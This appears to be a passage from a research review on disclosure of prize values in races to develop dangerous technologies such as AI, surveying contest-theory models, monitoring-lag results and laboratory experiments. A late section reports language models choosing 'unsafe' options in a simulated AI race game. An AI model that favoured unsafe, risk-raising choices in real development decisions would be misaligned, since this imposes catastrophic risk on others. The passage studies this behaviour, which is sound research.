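At w = 3, the system goes untested only if the informed developer has the low value and wins. That happens in 10.9 percent of races under secrecy. Disclosure raises the share to 12.5 percent, because the rival puts in less effort when it knows the developer's value is low, and so loses more often. At w = 1, the winner runs the tests only if it is the informed developer and has the high value. Disclosure makes that developer more likely to win, so the share of untested systems falls from 61.5 to 60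 percent.

In both cases, disclosure therefore moves safety in the same direction as before, but by changing who wins rather than how much effort is left for precautions.

With a common value, disclosure can also inform the winner's decision about testing. Suppose the tests cost 0.3, ignoring their small effect on effort, and are worth running if the prize is 4 but not if it is 1. Under secrecy, the uninformed rival wins twice as often when the prize is small as when it is large, so if it wins, the prize is probably small. The prize's expected value is then only 2, and the tests would save 0.2 on average, less than they cost. The rival therefore skips them, and in about 19 percent of races it deploys a system worth 4 without testing it. Disclosure prevents this mistake. The winner would also avoid it by learning the system's value before deployment, as an AI developer with a finished system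 to examine seems likely to do.

### Larger prizes and greater danger

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, comes closest to modelling both unequal prize values and safety. Each player chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions improve its chance of winning, but a catastrophe hurts everyone if any player passes an unknown threshold, so the risk depends on the least restrained player. A catastrophe costs each player 1 compared with losing safely. Winning is worth π, which can differ between players, and everyone knows each player's π.

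In any equilibrium where players don't randomise, they all choose the same restrictions. A player that is more careful than its most reckless rival gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions to match. The player with the largest π determines how much restraint the group can sustain, because it gains the most from choosing looser restrictions than the others.

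If risk rises in proportion to looseness, the best equilibrium between two players has a catastrophe probability of

1 / [1 + 4(1 + π/2) / (απ)],

where π is the larger of the two values and α plays the same part as the power r in the lottery formula. With π = 0.1 and α = 3, the probability is 6.7 percent. Doubling the prize to 0.2 raises it to 12 percent. Keeping the prize at 0.1 but making the contest ten times as decisive raises it to 42 percent, even though every player fears a catastrophe ten times as much as it values winning. There is also always a worse equilibrium in which everyone abandons restraint.

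Polborn's result suggests when hidden values would matter, although Polborn doesn't study them. If the rival's π is 0.1 and the informed developer's is either 0.05 or 0.2, proof of the low value would let both settle on a risk of 6.7 percent, while proof of the high value would imply a risk of 12 percent. Each side wins half the time in either case, so a developer with the low value has a clear reason to disclose it. If the two possible values were 0.02 and 0.05, disclosure would change nothing, because the rival would set the level of restraint anyway.

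Armstrong and colleagues find in their 2013 model that extra teams usually increase the danger, whereas Polborn finds that two players are the worst case when π is at most 1. With more players, a small loosening is less likely to decide who wins, but a catastrophe is just as bad for the player that causes it.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety towards speed. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though the expected value of reaching artificial general intelligence is negative. Dziuda, one of the three co-authors, explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

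A numerical example shows how this fits with the definition of prize value. Suppose a safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 0 and a catastrophe −5, and that the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent whoever wins. Winning is then worth −0.5 on average and losing −1.25. Everyone would be better off without the race, but winning is still 0.75 better than losing. Evidence that the technology is worth less than people hoped would slow the race only if it also reduced that difference.

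*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contains a sharper version of this argument. The loss from a catastrophe appears in every player's payoff whoever deploys first, so it cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, and a larger shared catastrophe doesn't deter anyone. The loss doesn't cancel out in the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, where a developer's own precautions affect whether a disaster happens if it wins, so proof of greater danger could make the developer more careful.

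Firms' resources may matter as well as the prize. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always makes the breakthrough come sooner, but that the effect on risk changes sign at the critical market size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because firms can then afford both speed and precautions. Proof of a large prize might attract investors as well as alarm rivals, and the investors' money could ease the fixed limit on capacity that makes racing so harmful to safety in the lottery example.

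### How much of the danger the prize explains

Gan tries to quantify the contribution of the prize. In the model, three labs go through a period of rapid progress during which AI increasingly automates its own development. Each lab gains from finishing early, partly because this improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, and bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In the main scenario, racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. A shared limit on research would extend the period to 69 months and cut the probability to 4.1 percent.

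If the contest for the prize is removed first, more than 90 percent of the gap between those two probabilities closes. This share depends on the order of removal, because a lab that ignores most of the danger also gives more weight to every private benefit of speed, including the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap, or 44 percent if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent rather than 75 percent.

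These shares are less informative about the size of the prize than they look, because Gan sets the contest's sensitivity to match an assumed racing speed. Discounting and the shared danger account for less than a tenth of the incentive needed to reach that speed, so the contest must supply the rest. A smaller prize in a more sensitive contest could presumably produce the same speed. The model also assumes that every lab has the same information about the prize, so it can't show how labs would react to news about the prize's value.

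The scenario does show that slowing down could reduce the risk of catastrophe much more than a larger safety budget could. If every lab had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, up from 5 percent, the probability of catastrophe in a race would fall only to 53.6 percent. In this scenario, a disclosure that made labs race faster could do harm that even a large increase in safety research would not undo.

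A larger prize doesn't necessarily reduce safety when customers can punish failures. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies firms that build products on another company's language model and pay for accidents such as bad legal advice. Competition generally leads these firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because a safer product lowers a firm's costs and helps it take sales from rivals. A larger market should strengthen this incentive, because accident costs grow with sales while a firm can use the same safety training for every customer. The analysis excludes catastrophes, and the company that provides the language model may still invest too little in safety because it doesn't capture all the benefits.

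Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can make firms deploy too early or too late. An advantage to moving first can make them deploy too early, especially if their technologies are similar. But a firm may also wait too long in order to learn from a rival's experience. Proof that a common prize is large would strengthen the temptation to deploy early, but it would also make learning from a rival's early experience more valuable.

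## Theory: disclosure delays in a continuing race

In the contests so far, each developer chooses its effort once. Real developers can watch each other for years, slow down to see whether a rival follows, and speed up again if it doesn't. Two developers might therefore restrain each other without a treaty, because each can threaten to race if the other does. But the threat is weak if a developer can speed up for years before its rival finds out.

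### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each of two firms choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm that races for a year gains one unit of capability. The safety threshold described earlier rises by g units a year, where g is between 0 and 1, so a racing firm's capability grows faster than the threshold.

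Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, both firms face the same hazard λ, the yearly rate of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm that pauses above the threshold stays in danger until safety catches up.

A firm with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns profit at the rate

e^(αA − βB), with α greater than β.

A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's. Development has no direct cost, so a firm's only reason to slow down is the danger.

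Suppose α = 0.10, β = 0.06 and g = 0.5, and firms discount future profits at r = 0.08 a year. If both race, their profits grow by about 4 percent a year for as long as they avoid a disaster. If both advance only as fast as the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, their profits grow by about 2 percent a year with no risk.

The outcome depends on the size of the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh first consider firms that respond only to the current capabilities and safety threshold, not to past behavior. For a constant hazard, they find three regions.

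- Below (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.02 in the example, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Pacing costs the firms more in lost growth than it saves them in risk.
- Between 0.02 and 0.05, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, or 0.05, pacing is still an equilibrium but universal racing is not. A firm in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did, because the hazard it avoids exceeds the growth it gives up.

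If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold equally valuable.

In the middle region, firms can get stuck in a race that neither wants. At a hazard of 0.03, pacing is worth 16.7 times a firm's current annual profit and a joint race is worth 14.3 times, but a firm that slows down alone falls behind a rival that keeps racing. By the time the leader is far above the threshold, it would rather keep racing than wait for safety to catch up, because during a long pause it would forgo growth and remain exposed to the hazard.

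### Racing unseen

With the deployment lag added, a firm's new capability stays hidden for L years, during which it affects neither profits nor danger. Fudenberg and Koh consider a simple arrangement to keep firms pacing, in which each firm paces as long as everything it has seen of its rival is consistent with pacing. If it sees anything else, it races forever.

A firm that cheats speeds up its internal development from g to 1. For the next L years its rival sees only models from before the change, so it keeps pacing. By the time the first faster model appears and the rival starts to race, the cheat has a lead of L(1 − g) units. The rival can't develop faster than the cheat, so it never closes the gap. The cheat keeps the extra profit from its lead until a disaster ends the race.

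With a constant hazard, the value of cheating works out as

B(L) = 1/a − (1/a − 1/b)·e^(−aL),

where a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. Pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), or 16.7 in the example. Both values count from the moment when the firm's choice begins to affect its profits. At a hazard of 0.03, cheating is worth 15.5 if the lag is three years and 17.8 if it is ten. The two options are equally good at a lag of about 6.3 years, which is the critical lag L*. In the middle region, mutual restraint is possible only if L is no longer than L*.

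| Hazard per year | Value of pacing | Value of a joint race | Longest lag that allows pacing (L*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.022 | 16.7 | 16.1 | 1.1 years |
| 0.025 | 16.7 | 15.4 | 2.9 years |
| 0.03 | 16.7 | 14.3 | 6.3 years |
| 0.04 | 16.7 | 12.5 | 16.2 years |

A lower hazard calls for faster disclosure because the race itself is the punishment for cheating, and that punishment is weaker when the hazard is lower. At a hazard of 0.022, a joint race is worth 3 percent less than pacing, so a firm that cheats needs a lead of only slightly more than half a unit to make up the loss. At 0.03, the race is worth 14 percent less, and the firm needs a lead of more than three units. Below 0.02, even immediate disclosure fails to sustain pacing, and from 0.05 upwards pacing is an equilibrium however long the disclosure lag is.

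The critical lag also depends on the rate of safety progress and the discount rate. If safety progress sped up from 0.5 to 0.6 units a year, the critical lag at a hazard of 0.03 would rise from 6.3 to 14.2 years. If firms discounted the future at 10 percent instead of 8, it would fall to 4.8 years.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through an outside evaluator working inside the company. But joint racing remains an equilibrium however long or short the delay, so faster disclosure makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that undeployed systems are harmless, which is doubtful for AI systems that developers already use internally.

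### If the value of progress were hidden

In this model, firms hide their progress, but everyone knows what progress is worth. The closest thing to the value of the prize is α, which measures how much a firm gains from its own capability and is the same for both firms. What follows is speculative because it applies the model's payoff formulas to a case that Fudenberg and Koh don't study.

Suppose the hazard is 0.03 and the lag is five years. The rival's α is 0.10, as before, but the informed developer's is either 0.09 or 0.11. The critical lag is 9.7 years for the low type and 3.2 years for the high type, so the low type would keep to a pacing policy and the high type would cheat.

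A rival that doesn't know which type it faces must weigh two possible mistakes. If it paces and the developer cheats, the rival falls 2.5 units behind before it notices. If it races and the developer would have paced, it starts an unnecessary race. On these numbers, the rival would pace only if it thought the low type was at least 86 percent likely.

Both types would like the rival to believe that their α is low. The low type wants mutual restraint, while the high type wants to build its lead while the rival holds back. So, as before, only proof would convince the rival, which would take silence as a sign of the high type. Disclosure by the low type makes the race safer here because it lets the low type and the rival pace. It doesn't add to the danger from a high type, which would have raced anyway and whose capability determines the hazard. If α turned out to be 0.12, the critical lag would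 be zero, and disclosure would not restrain the developer however fast it was.

### Stopping for good

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can't change speed. Each advances at the same rate until it stops, and then it can't restart. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from having it, so it ends when both firms stop.

If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race can't go beyond a certain point. At that point, a firm would stop if it thought its rival's capability would stay at its current level. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

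The result changes when news of a stop arrives late. A firm that stops first then watches its profits shrink while its unsuspecting rival races on and keeps the danger alive. Fudenberg and Koh work out an example in which the hazard is constant and greater than α, so that each firm would prefer to stop immediately if the other did. Racing until disaster strikes can still be an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than

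(λ − α + β) / (rα).

With the earlier values of r, α and β, this limit is 20 years at a hazard of 0.2 and 10 years at a hazard of 0.12. As in the model with adjustable speeds, the news must arrive sooner when the technology is less dangerous.

When news travels faster than this limit, the firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of the example. But each would prefer to stop second, because the firm that continues until it hears the news earns a little extra profit. Both may therefore continue past the stopping point for a while, each waiting for the other to stop first. Faster monitoring reduces both the extra profit and the length of this delay.

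### Faster news and doubtful rivals

So far, each firm has known that the other would stop if stopping were in its interest. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that either firm may be a "crazy type" that never stops. The firms then have two ways to coordinate, and faster news helps one method but undermines the other.

One way to end the race is for a firm to stop first and hope that its rival follows. Faster news helps here, since a rational rival responds sooner. The other way is for both firms to stop at a date they both expect. Each is then tempted to keep going until it has confirmation that the other has stopped, and faster news reduces what each loses by waiting.

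Take the hazard of 0.2 again, and suppose each firm thinks there is a 26 percent chance that its rival is rational. Putting these numbers into their formulas gives the following pattern:

| Average delay before a stop becomes known | What two rational firms do |
|---|---|
| 10 years | Both may stop immediately, or both may race forever |
| 5 years | Both race forever in every equilibrium |
| 2 years | The chance that both race forever is at most 61 percent |

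Cutting the disclosure delay from ten years to five removes the only peaceful outcome. Cutting it to two years makes stopping first attractive enough to restore some restraint. If each firm believed there was less than about a 13 percent chance that its rival was rational, even immediate disclosure would not prevent the race.

Fudenberg and Koh treat the crazy type as irrational, but a rival could not tell it from a developer that valued winning too highly ever to stop. On that reading, this model is closer than their other model to a race with a hidden prize value. It also suggests that evidence about motives could work where faster monitoring fails. If both firms could prove that they were rational, they would stop in every equilibrium even with a five-year delay.

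### When disclosure redirects the rival

A developer that learns of a rival's discovery can change what it works on as well as how fast it works. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, study two firms that race to develop a product, such as a vaccine, for a prize of known size. Each firm can develop the product with an existing technology or first do research to find a faster one. A firm that finds the faster technology may hide its discovery.

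Suppose it takes 2.5 years on average to develop the product with the old technology. Finding the new technology takes a year of research, and developing the product with it takes another year. If discoveries are public but firms can't patent them, both firms start with research. As soon as one succeeds, the other gives up research and rushes to develop the product with the old technology, because it no longer has time to find the new technology and then develop the product with it.

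If the first firm keeps its discovery secret, its rival can't make that switch and may go on spending time and money to find something the first firm already has. Secrecy is valuable to the first firm because it keeps the rival working on the wrong thing.

A patent gives the discoverer a reason to disclose, since it can then sell its rival a licence. But the rival will pay no more than the licence adds to its best alternative, and disclosure improves that alternative because the rival then knows to stop its research. The prior-use defence also lets a firm keep using a technology it found independently, even after another firm patents it. The stronger this defence, the less a patent is worth compared with secrecy.

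Kim and Poggi find that firms conceal their discoveries when the prize is large and the prior-use defence is strong. In the example, if a prior-use claim always succeeds, firms patent and license every discovery only when the prize is less than 5.2 times the expected cost of developing the product with the old technology. If such claims always fail, firms patent and license every discovery however large the prize. A larger prize increases the discoverer's loss from a stronger competitor, but it doesn't increase the part of the licence fee that reflects savings in development costs.

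So if both sides learn from a developer's disclosure that the prize is worth more than they thought, they may become more secretive about later discoveries. Kim and Poggi count the resulting slowdown as a loss, in a model without disasters. In a dangerous race, a slowdown might be welcome, but secrecy would also lengthen the detection lag that makes it hard for firms to pace each other.

### When better information is a disadvantage

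In the lottery contest with a common prize, the informed developer won less often than its rival but earned more. Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Startups and Upstarts*, describe a continuing race in which the better-informed firm wins less often and also earns less.

In their model, an established firm and a startup each receive a private signal about whether an innovation is feasible at all, and the established firm's signal is more accurate. The prize for success is known and is the same for both firms. Both then pay a running cost for as long as they stay in the race, and they become more pessimistic as time passes without success. Either can quit for good at any time, and the other sees it quit.

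Suppose the innovation has a 50 percent chance of being feasible. The established firm's signal is right 80 percent of the time and the startup's 70 percent. A firm that has nothing more to learn from its rival quits when it thinks the chance of feasibility is down to 25 percent.

After a bad signal, the established firm puts the chance of feasibility at 20 percent and stays out. The startup's signal is too unreliable to be worth waiting to learn. The startup sees that its rival has stayed out and infers the bad signal. It quits if its own signal was also bad, but if its signal was good, it puts the chance at 37 percent and carries on alone.

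The established firm enters after a good signal. The two firms then learn each other's signals as the race goes on, quit at the same time and have equal chances of winning, so the startup's whole advantage comes from the races it runs alone. Awaya and Krishna's formulas give the startup a 21.3 percent chance of winning overall, compared with 18.3 percent for the established firm.

They prove that this is the only equilibrium outcome when the established firm's information is much better than the startup's. The established firm suffers because it has little reason to pay to learn from a rival that knows less. What it knows doesn't hurt it, since each firm would still gain from improving its own information. When the firms can't see each other quit, neither can learn from the other, and the better-informed firm earns more.

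The startup in this example also has a reason to hide good news. If it proved at the outset that its signal was good, an established firm with a bad signal would put the chance of feasibility at 37 percent too, and would join the race. The startup's chance of winning would then fall from 15.8 to 7.9 percent.

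## Experiments: contests, disclosure games and AI race games

In the main lottery example, disclosing a private value changes expected total effort by at most about 6 percent. An experiment could easily miss an effect that small, because people who play such contests for money often spend far more than the theory predicts, and by widely varying amounts. Experiments on disclosure itself give clearer results. They measure how often people prove what they know and what others infer from silence. In the lottery contest, that inference can determine whether voluntary disclosure raises or lowers effort.

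### Spending too much to win

Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2019), in *Information disclosure in contests with endogenous entry*, tested the effect of disclosing the number of contestants, not the value of the prize. They put 216 students into groups of six, which played a lottery contest for 41 rounds. Everyone knew that the prize was always 120 points. In each round, a player could take a sure payment and stay out, or enter and choose how much to invest. The sure payment was 6 points in half the groups and 48 in the rest. In half the groups at each payment level, entrants learned before investing how many others had entered.

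In equilibrium, disclosing the number of entrants doesn't change average investment. The table shows what players did in rounds 26 to 40, once they had experience.

| Sure payment | Number of entrants | Share who entered (predicted) | Average investment by entrants (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Hidden | 48% (77%) | 44.6 (19.9) |
| 6 | Disclosed | 57% (77%) | 35.4 (19.9) |
| 48 | Hidden | 36% (23%) | 28.9 (20.5) |
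| 48 | Disclosed | 37% (23%) | 45.7 (20.5) |

Disclosure raised investment by 58 percent when the sure payment was 48. When the payment was 6, investment was lower with disclosure, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

A high sure payment keeps many players out, so an entrant who doesn't know the number of rivals invests less, since there may be none. With disclosure, an entrant who is alone can win by investing nothing. But players who knew they faced one or two rivals invested so heavily that disclosure still raised average investment. Boosey and colleagues explain this by the joy of winning and by regret at having given up the sure payment only to lose.

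Entrants in all four conditions overbid, spending 41 to 123 percent more than they would in equilibrium if they cared only about their expected earnings.

Overbidding makes small effects hard to detect, partly because it varies widely between groups. With nine groups in each condition, the 95 percent confidence intervals for average investment extend roughly 17 to 27 percent either side of the average. With that much variation, an experiment would need about 700 groups in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5 percent difference.

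The joy of winning can also shrink the effect of disclosure on effort. Suppose winning gives each player satisfaction worth another 2.5 in the example where the informed player's value is 1 or 4 and the rival's is 3. The informed player then competes as if its value were 3.5 or 6.5, and the rival as if its own were 5.5. The informed player's two types are much more alike, so the rival gains less from knowing which one it faces. In the lottery formulas, disclosure then raises expected total effort by only 0.35 percent, compared with 5 percent without the added satisfaction. If the prize has a common value of 1 or 4, the same satisfaction cuts the increase from 11 percent to about 2 percent. These reductions depend on the satisfaction being a fixed amount. If it grew in proportion to the prize, the increases would stay at 5 and 11 percent.

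### Hidden costs and hidden values

In *An experimental study of bidding in contests of incomplete information*, Brookins and Ryvkin (2025) varied whether players knew each other's costs of effort, which affect competition in much the same way as private values. They ran contests with two or four players. In some, all players had the same known cost. In others, costs differed, and players knew either everyone's cost or only their own. The theory predicts that hiding costs affects bids differently in two-player contests than in larger ones, and the results partly agreed.

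In *Sequential Contests with Incomplete Information*, Brookins, Matros and Tzachrista study a contest that is closer to a race with a hidden prize. One player invests before the other, and the players' prize values are either public or private. Simple rules of thumb fit the results better than the theory does. In particular, first movers invested about half of what the prize was worth to them.

In a lottery contest between two players with the same known value for the prize, the first mover should invest a quarter of that value. More generally, a first mover with value v should invest v²/(4w) against a rival with value w, as long as the rival still finds it worthwhile to compete. If w doubles, the first mover should halve its investment. A player that always invests half its own value ignores w, so proof of the rival's value would not change its investment.

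A wide spread of bids in an all-pay contest is hard to interpret. Rentschler and Turocy (2015) note that bidders randomize in the equilibrium of many all-pay auctions, so the very timid and very aggressive bids in *Valuation Structure in Incomplete Information Contests* are not necessarily mistakes. Randomization doesn't explain the bids that could be expected to lose money even if they won.

### How much people disclose

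Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025), in *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning*, tested unravelling in an imaginary labour market. Each group had six workers, with productivities of 607, 582, 551, 510, 448 and 200. Workers could pay to prove their productivity and receive that amount as their wage. Those who stayed silent each received the average productivity of the silent workers. A formula set the wages, so no employer could misread silence.

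Suppose proof costs 100. If nobody discloses, every worker earns 483. The best worker, whose productivity is 607, gains by disclosing and earns 507 after paying for proof. The average of the others is only 458, so the next best worker gains by disclosing too and earns 482. The chain continues until only the least productive worker is silent, but the fifth worker has to foresee what four others will do. If proof costs only 28, the best three workers gain by disclosing even if nobody else does, which makes the chain much shorter.

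In some groups, workers decided whether to disclose without seeing the others' choices. In others, they could watch the current choices on a screen for five minutes and change their own. In equilibrium, the five most productive workers disclose in every condition. Across the 44 groups, they disclosed at the following rates.

| | Proof costs 100 | Proof costs 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers can't see each other's choices | 55% | 78% |
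| Workers see each other's current choices | 67% | 95% |

When proof cost 100 and workers couldn't see each other's choices, none of the fifth-best workers disclosed, possibly because few people reason that many steps ahead. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 82 percent of people reasoned at least one step ahead, 45 percent at least three and only 7 percent at least five. The effect of cheaper proof is well supported statistically, but the rise from 55 to 67 percent could be due to chance.

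A single informed developer has an easier problem because it doesn't have to predict what other informed developers will do. Benndorf and colleagues report that sellers reasoned relatively well in an experiment by Li and Schipper in which only one seller had to decide. A single informed developer may still have to think ahead. In the earlier example with values of 1, 4 and 25, the lowest type gains from disclosing only after the rival has ruled out 25.

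### How people read silence

The rival may still misread silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play both the sender and the receiver of verifiable information. According to Benndorf and colleagues' summary, receivers were too optimistic about silent senders, so senders disclosed good news and withheld worse news. Feedback moved both sides closer to equilibrium.

Sheth built on that design with 173 people in Nottingham. A sender drew a number from 1 to 5 and either proved it or stayed silent. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders for high ones. Some receivers faced one sender, while others faced two and named the one they preferred. The preferred sender then had a 75 percent chance of being the one paid. Everyone played 30 rounds without feedback.

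| Sender's number | Disclosed, one sender | Disclosed, two competing senders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 9% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 71% | 85% |
| 4 | 91% | 98% |
| 5 | 97% | 98% |

In equilibrium, every sender with a number above 1 discloses it. With one sender, the withheld numbers averaged 1.85, but receivers guessed 2.29 on average. They would have guessed 3 if they had learned nothing from silence, so they went about 62 percent of the way to the correct guess. Because the average guess was above 2, a sender with a 2 had little reason to disclose.

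Competition made senders disclose more, because receivers almost always preferred a sender who had disclosed to one who hadn't. The average withheld number fell to 1.62, but receivers still guessed 2.23 on average. They underestimated how often senders with middling and high numbers disclosed, so they didn't realise how strongly silence now indicated a low number. In a technology race, the rival reads the disclosure but doesn't choose between developers, so the pressure to disclose would have to come from someone else, such as investors or customers.

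People may get better at interpreting silence with practice. In an early experiment by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989), sellers disclosed more as the rounds went on. Sheth says the buyers eventually reached equilibrium, while Benndorf and colleagues say disclosure was still incomplete after 16 to 22 rounds. AI developers are unlikely to face the same decision that many times.

Senders in most of these games want to look as good as possible, unlike some developers in the lottery contest. Hagenbach and Perez-Richet (2018) studied senders whose preferences aren't that simple. According to Benndorf and colleagues, the results fit a model in which people rule out obviously bad choices step by step but don't necessarily reach equilibrium.

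### What misread silence does to a race

In the lottery contest, the informed developer gains from disclosing only if the rival then spends less, which also lowers total effort. If the rival learns nothing from silence, it spends the same against a silent developer as it would if disclosure were impossible, so voluntary disclosure can only lower total effort. Total effort can rise only if the rival infers something from silence and spends more as a result.

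The table applies this to the earlier examples, in which the value is 1 or 4 with equal probability. In the middle case, when a developer stays silent, the rival raises its probability that the developer is the type that stays silent from 50 to 80 percent. This is 60 percent of the way to the correct belief, roughly as far as Sheth's receivers moved.

| Expected total effort | No disclosure possible | Voluntary, silence ignored | Voluntary, silence partly understood | Voluntary, silence fully understood |
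|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private value, w = 3 | 1.174 | 1.158 | 1.193 | 1.232 |
| Private value, w = 1 | 0.692 | 0.631 | 0.643 | 0.650 |
| Common value | 1.125 | 1.000 | 1.150 | 1.250 |

The last column also gives the result of a legal duty to disclose, which doesn't depend on how well the rival interprets silence. If developers interpret silence as imperfectly as people in laboratories do, a duty would produce more effort than voluntary disclosure in all three cases. With a common value, the duty would raise effort by 11 percent and voluntary disclosure by about 2 percent. A large AI company can pay analysts to study a rival's silence, so it may interpret it better than a student who has a minute to guess in an experiment. But its analysts also have to work out whether the rival has any evidence to disclose.

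### People in an AI race

Unlike these experiments, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* includes a choice about safety, but it leaves out hidden information about the prize. Pairs of people recruited online played rival technology companies. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe choice moved the player forward 1.5 steps and paid slightly more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending each round.

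Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. Only winners then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

The main analysis covers 338 players. They made unsafe choices 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The researchers preregistered a comparison of the two higher levels, where the rates of unsafe choices were almost identical, and added the 10 percent level later. Players' willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices.

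The rules help explain why a maximum risk of 90 percent deterred so few people. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds. Two players who always choose the safe option tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins and earns 110.4 points, but with a 10 percent risk of losing them all, so the average is 99.4. A lead of half a step wins the whole prize, which makes the game closer to an all-pay auction than to a lottery. But if both players choose the unsafe option in every round, each earns only 6.8 points on average.

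Players seemed to respond to each other. After playing safe in one round, a player had almost twice the odds of being unsafe in the next if its opponent had just been unsafe. But some pairs may have been less careful than others, and in a model that allows for this, the odds were only about a third higher, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is also weak. When both players had just been safe, the one behind was more likely to turn unsafe, but this was statistically significant in one version of the main analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.11).

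The prize was always 100, and both players knew it. The results therefore can't show how a larger prize affects safety, let alone how players react when one of them proves that the prize is large. The setback also hurt only the winner, so we can learn little from the game about risks that developers impose on others.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game with the same known prize. They recorded 60 sequences of play from each model and compared them with 340 from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, was close to the human average of 56 percent. Three of Google's Gemini models ranged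 from 73 to 83 percent.

Each model also behaved more uniformly than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences into eleven common patterns. The human players showed all eleven, while all of Claude Opus 5's sequences fell into two and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

A model can make valid moves without understanding the game. On a test of 685 questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the group of seven, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs 17 percent of the time. Changing the story around the same game also changed the rate of unsafe choices by up to 34 percentage points when the letter P stood for the safe choice, but made no difference when Q did.

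Simulating players with language models is cheap enough to run the thousands of contests needed to detect a 5 percent effect of disclosure. But a large sample would not help if irrelevant changes to the wording of the prompt had a much bigger effect than disclosure. An experimenter would have to repeat every condition under many wordings, and the results would still describe only those models, not the people who run AI companies.

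### A direct test

None of these experiments lets a player with a hidden prize value prove that value and then spend separately on capability and safety. A direct test could pair an informed player, who sees the value, with a rival who knows only how likely each value is. In the private-value version, the rival would compete for a fixed prize of its own. In the common-value version, the winner would receive the hidden value, whichever player won.

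Some pairs would play under secrecy and others under a rule that always revealed the value. In a third group, the informed player would see the value and then choose whether to prove it. Some informed players could also commit to a policy before seeing the value, since theory predicts that they would often choose differently than they would after seeing it.

Each player would divide a budget between capability, safety and money to keep. Without the option to keep money, any extra spending on capability would have to come out of safety, so the design would impose the trade-off it was meant to measure. Spending on capability would raise a player's chance of winning, as in the lottery contest. The winner's spending on safety would lower the chance of a disaster that cost both players money.

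The experimenter should choose values for which the predicted effect is large. If a common prize is worth 100 with probability one quarter and 1 otherwise, the lottery formulas predict that disclosure raises average total effort by 61 percent. The increase would still be about 15 percent if players also got as much satisfaction from winning as the prize is worth on average. If one player's private value is 1 or 16 and the rival's is 8.5, the predicted increase is about a third, but the same amount of satisfaction from winning would cut it to less than 1 percent. These predictions ignore the disaster, so the experimenter would have to recalculate them for the full game.

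The players could also compete once for a prize worth nothing, which would show how much they will spend just to win. Whenever an informed player stays silent, the experimenter should ask the rival what it thinks the prize is worth. If disclosure failed to raise effort, the answers would help show whether the rival misread the silence or understood it but did not react.

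## Observation: firms, weapons programmes and AI developers

Outside the laboratory, researchers can't see what a firm or a state thinks a prize is worth, but they can look for cases where a rule suddenly changed how much competitors could see of one another. Two studies of firms do this with large samples. Both measure innovation but not safety, and in both, the rule revealed other information along with the value of a prize.

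### Earlier publication of patents

In 2000, the American patent office took about three and a half years on average to grant a patent, and the applicant could keep the application secret until the patent was granted. Under the American Inventors Protection Act of 1999, the office began to publish most new applications 18 months after filing. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the Senate to oppose this rule because they expected it to harm inventors and discourage invention.

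*Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) measures the new law's effect using 316,563 American applications from 1998 to 2003, each with a "twin" application for the same invention at the European Patent Office. Since 1977, the European office had published applications after 18 months, so the law changed the treatment of only the American twin. After the change, later inventors cited the American documents 14.7 percent more over ten years, and the first citations arrived at least a quarter sooner. Citations to the European twins did not fall to offset this increase.

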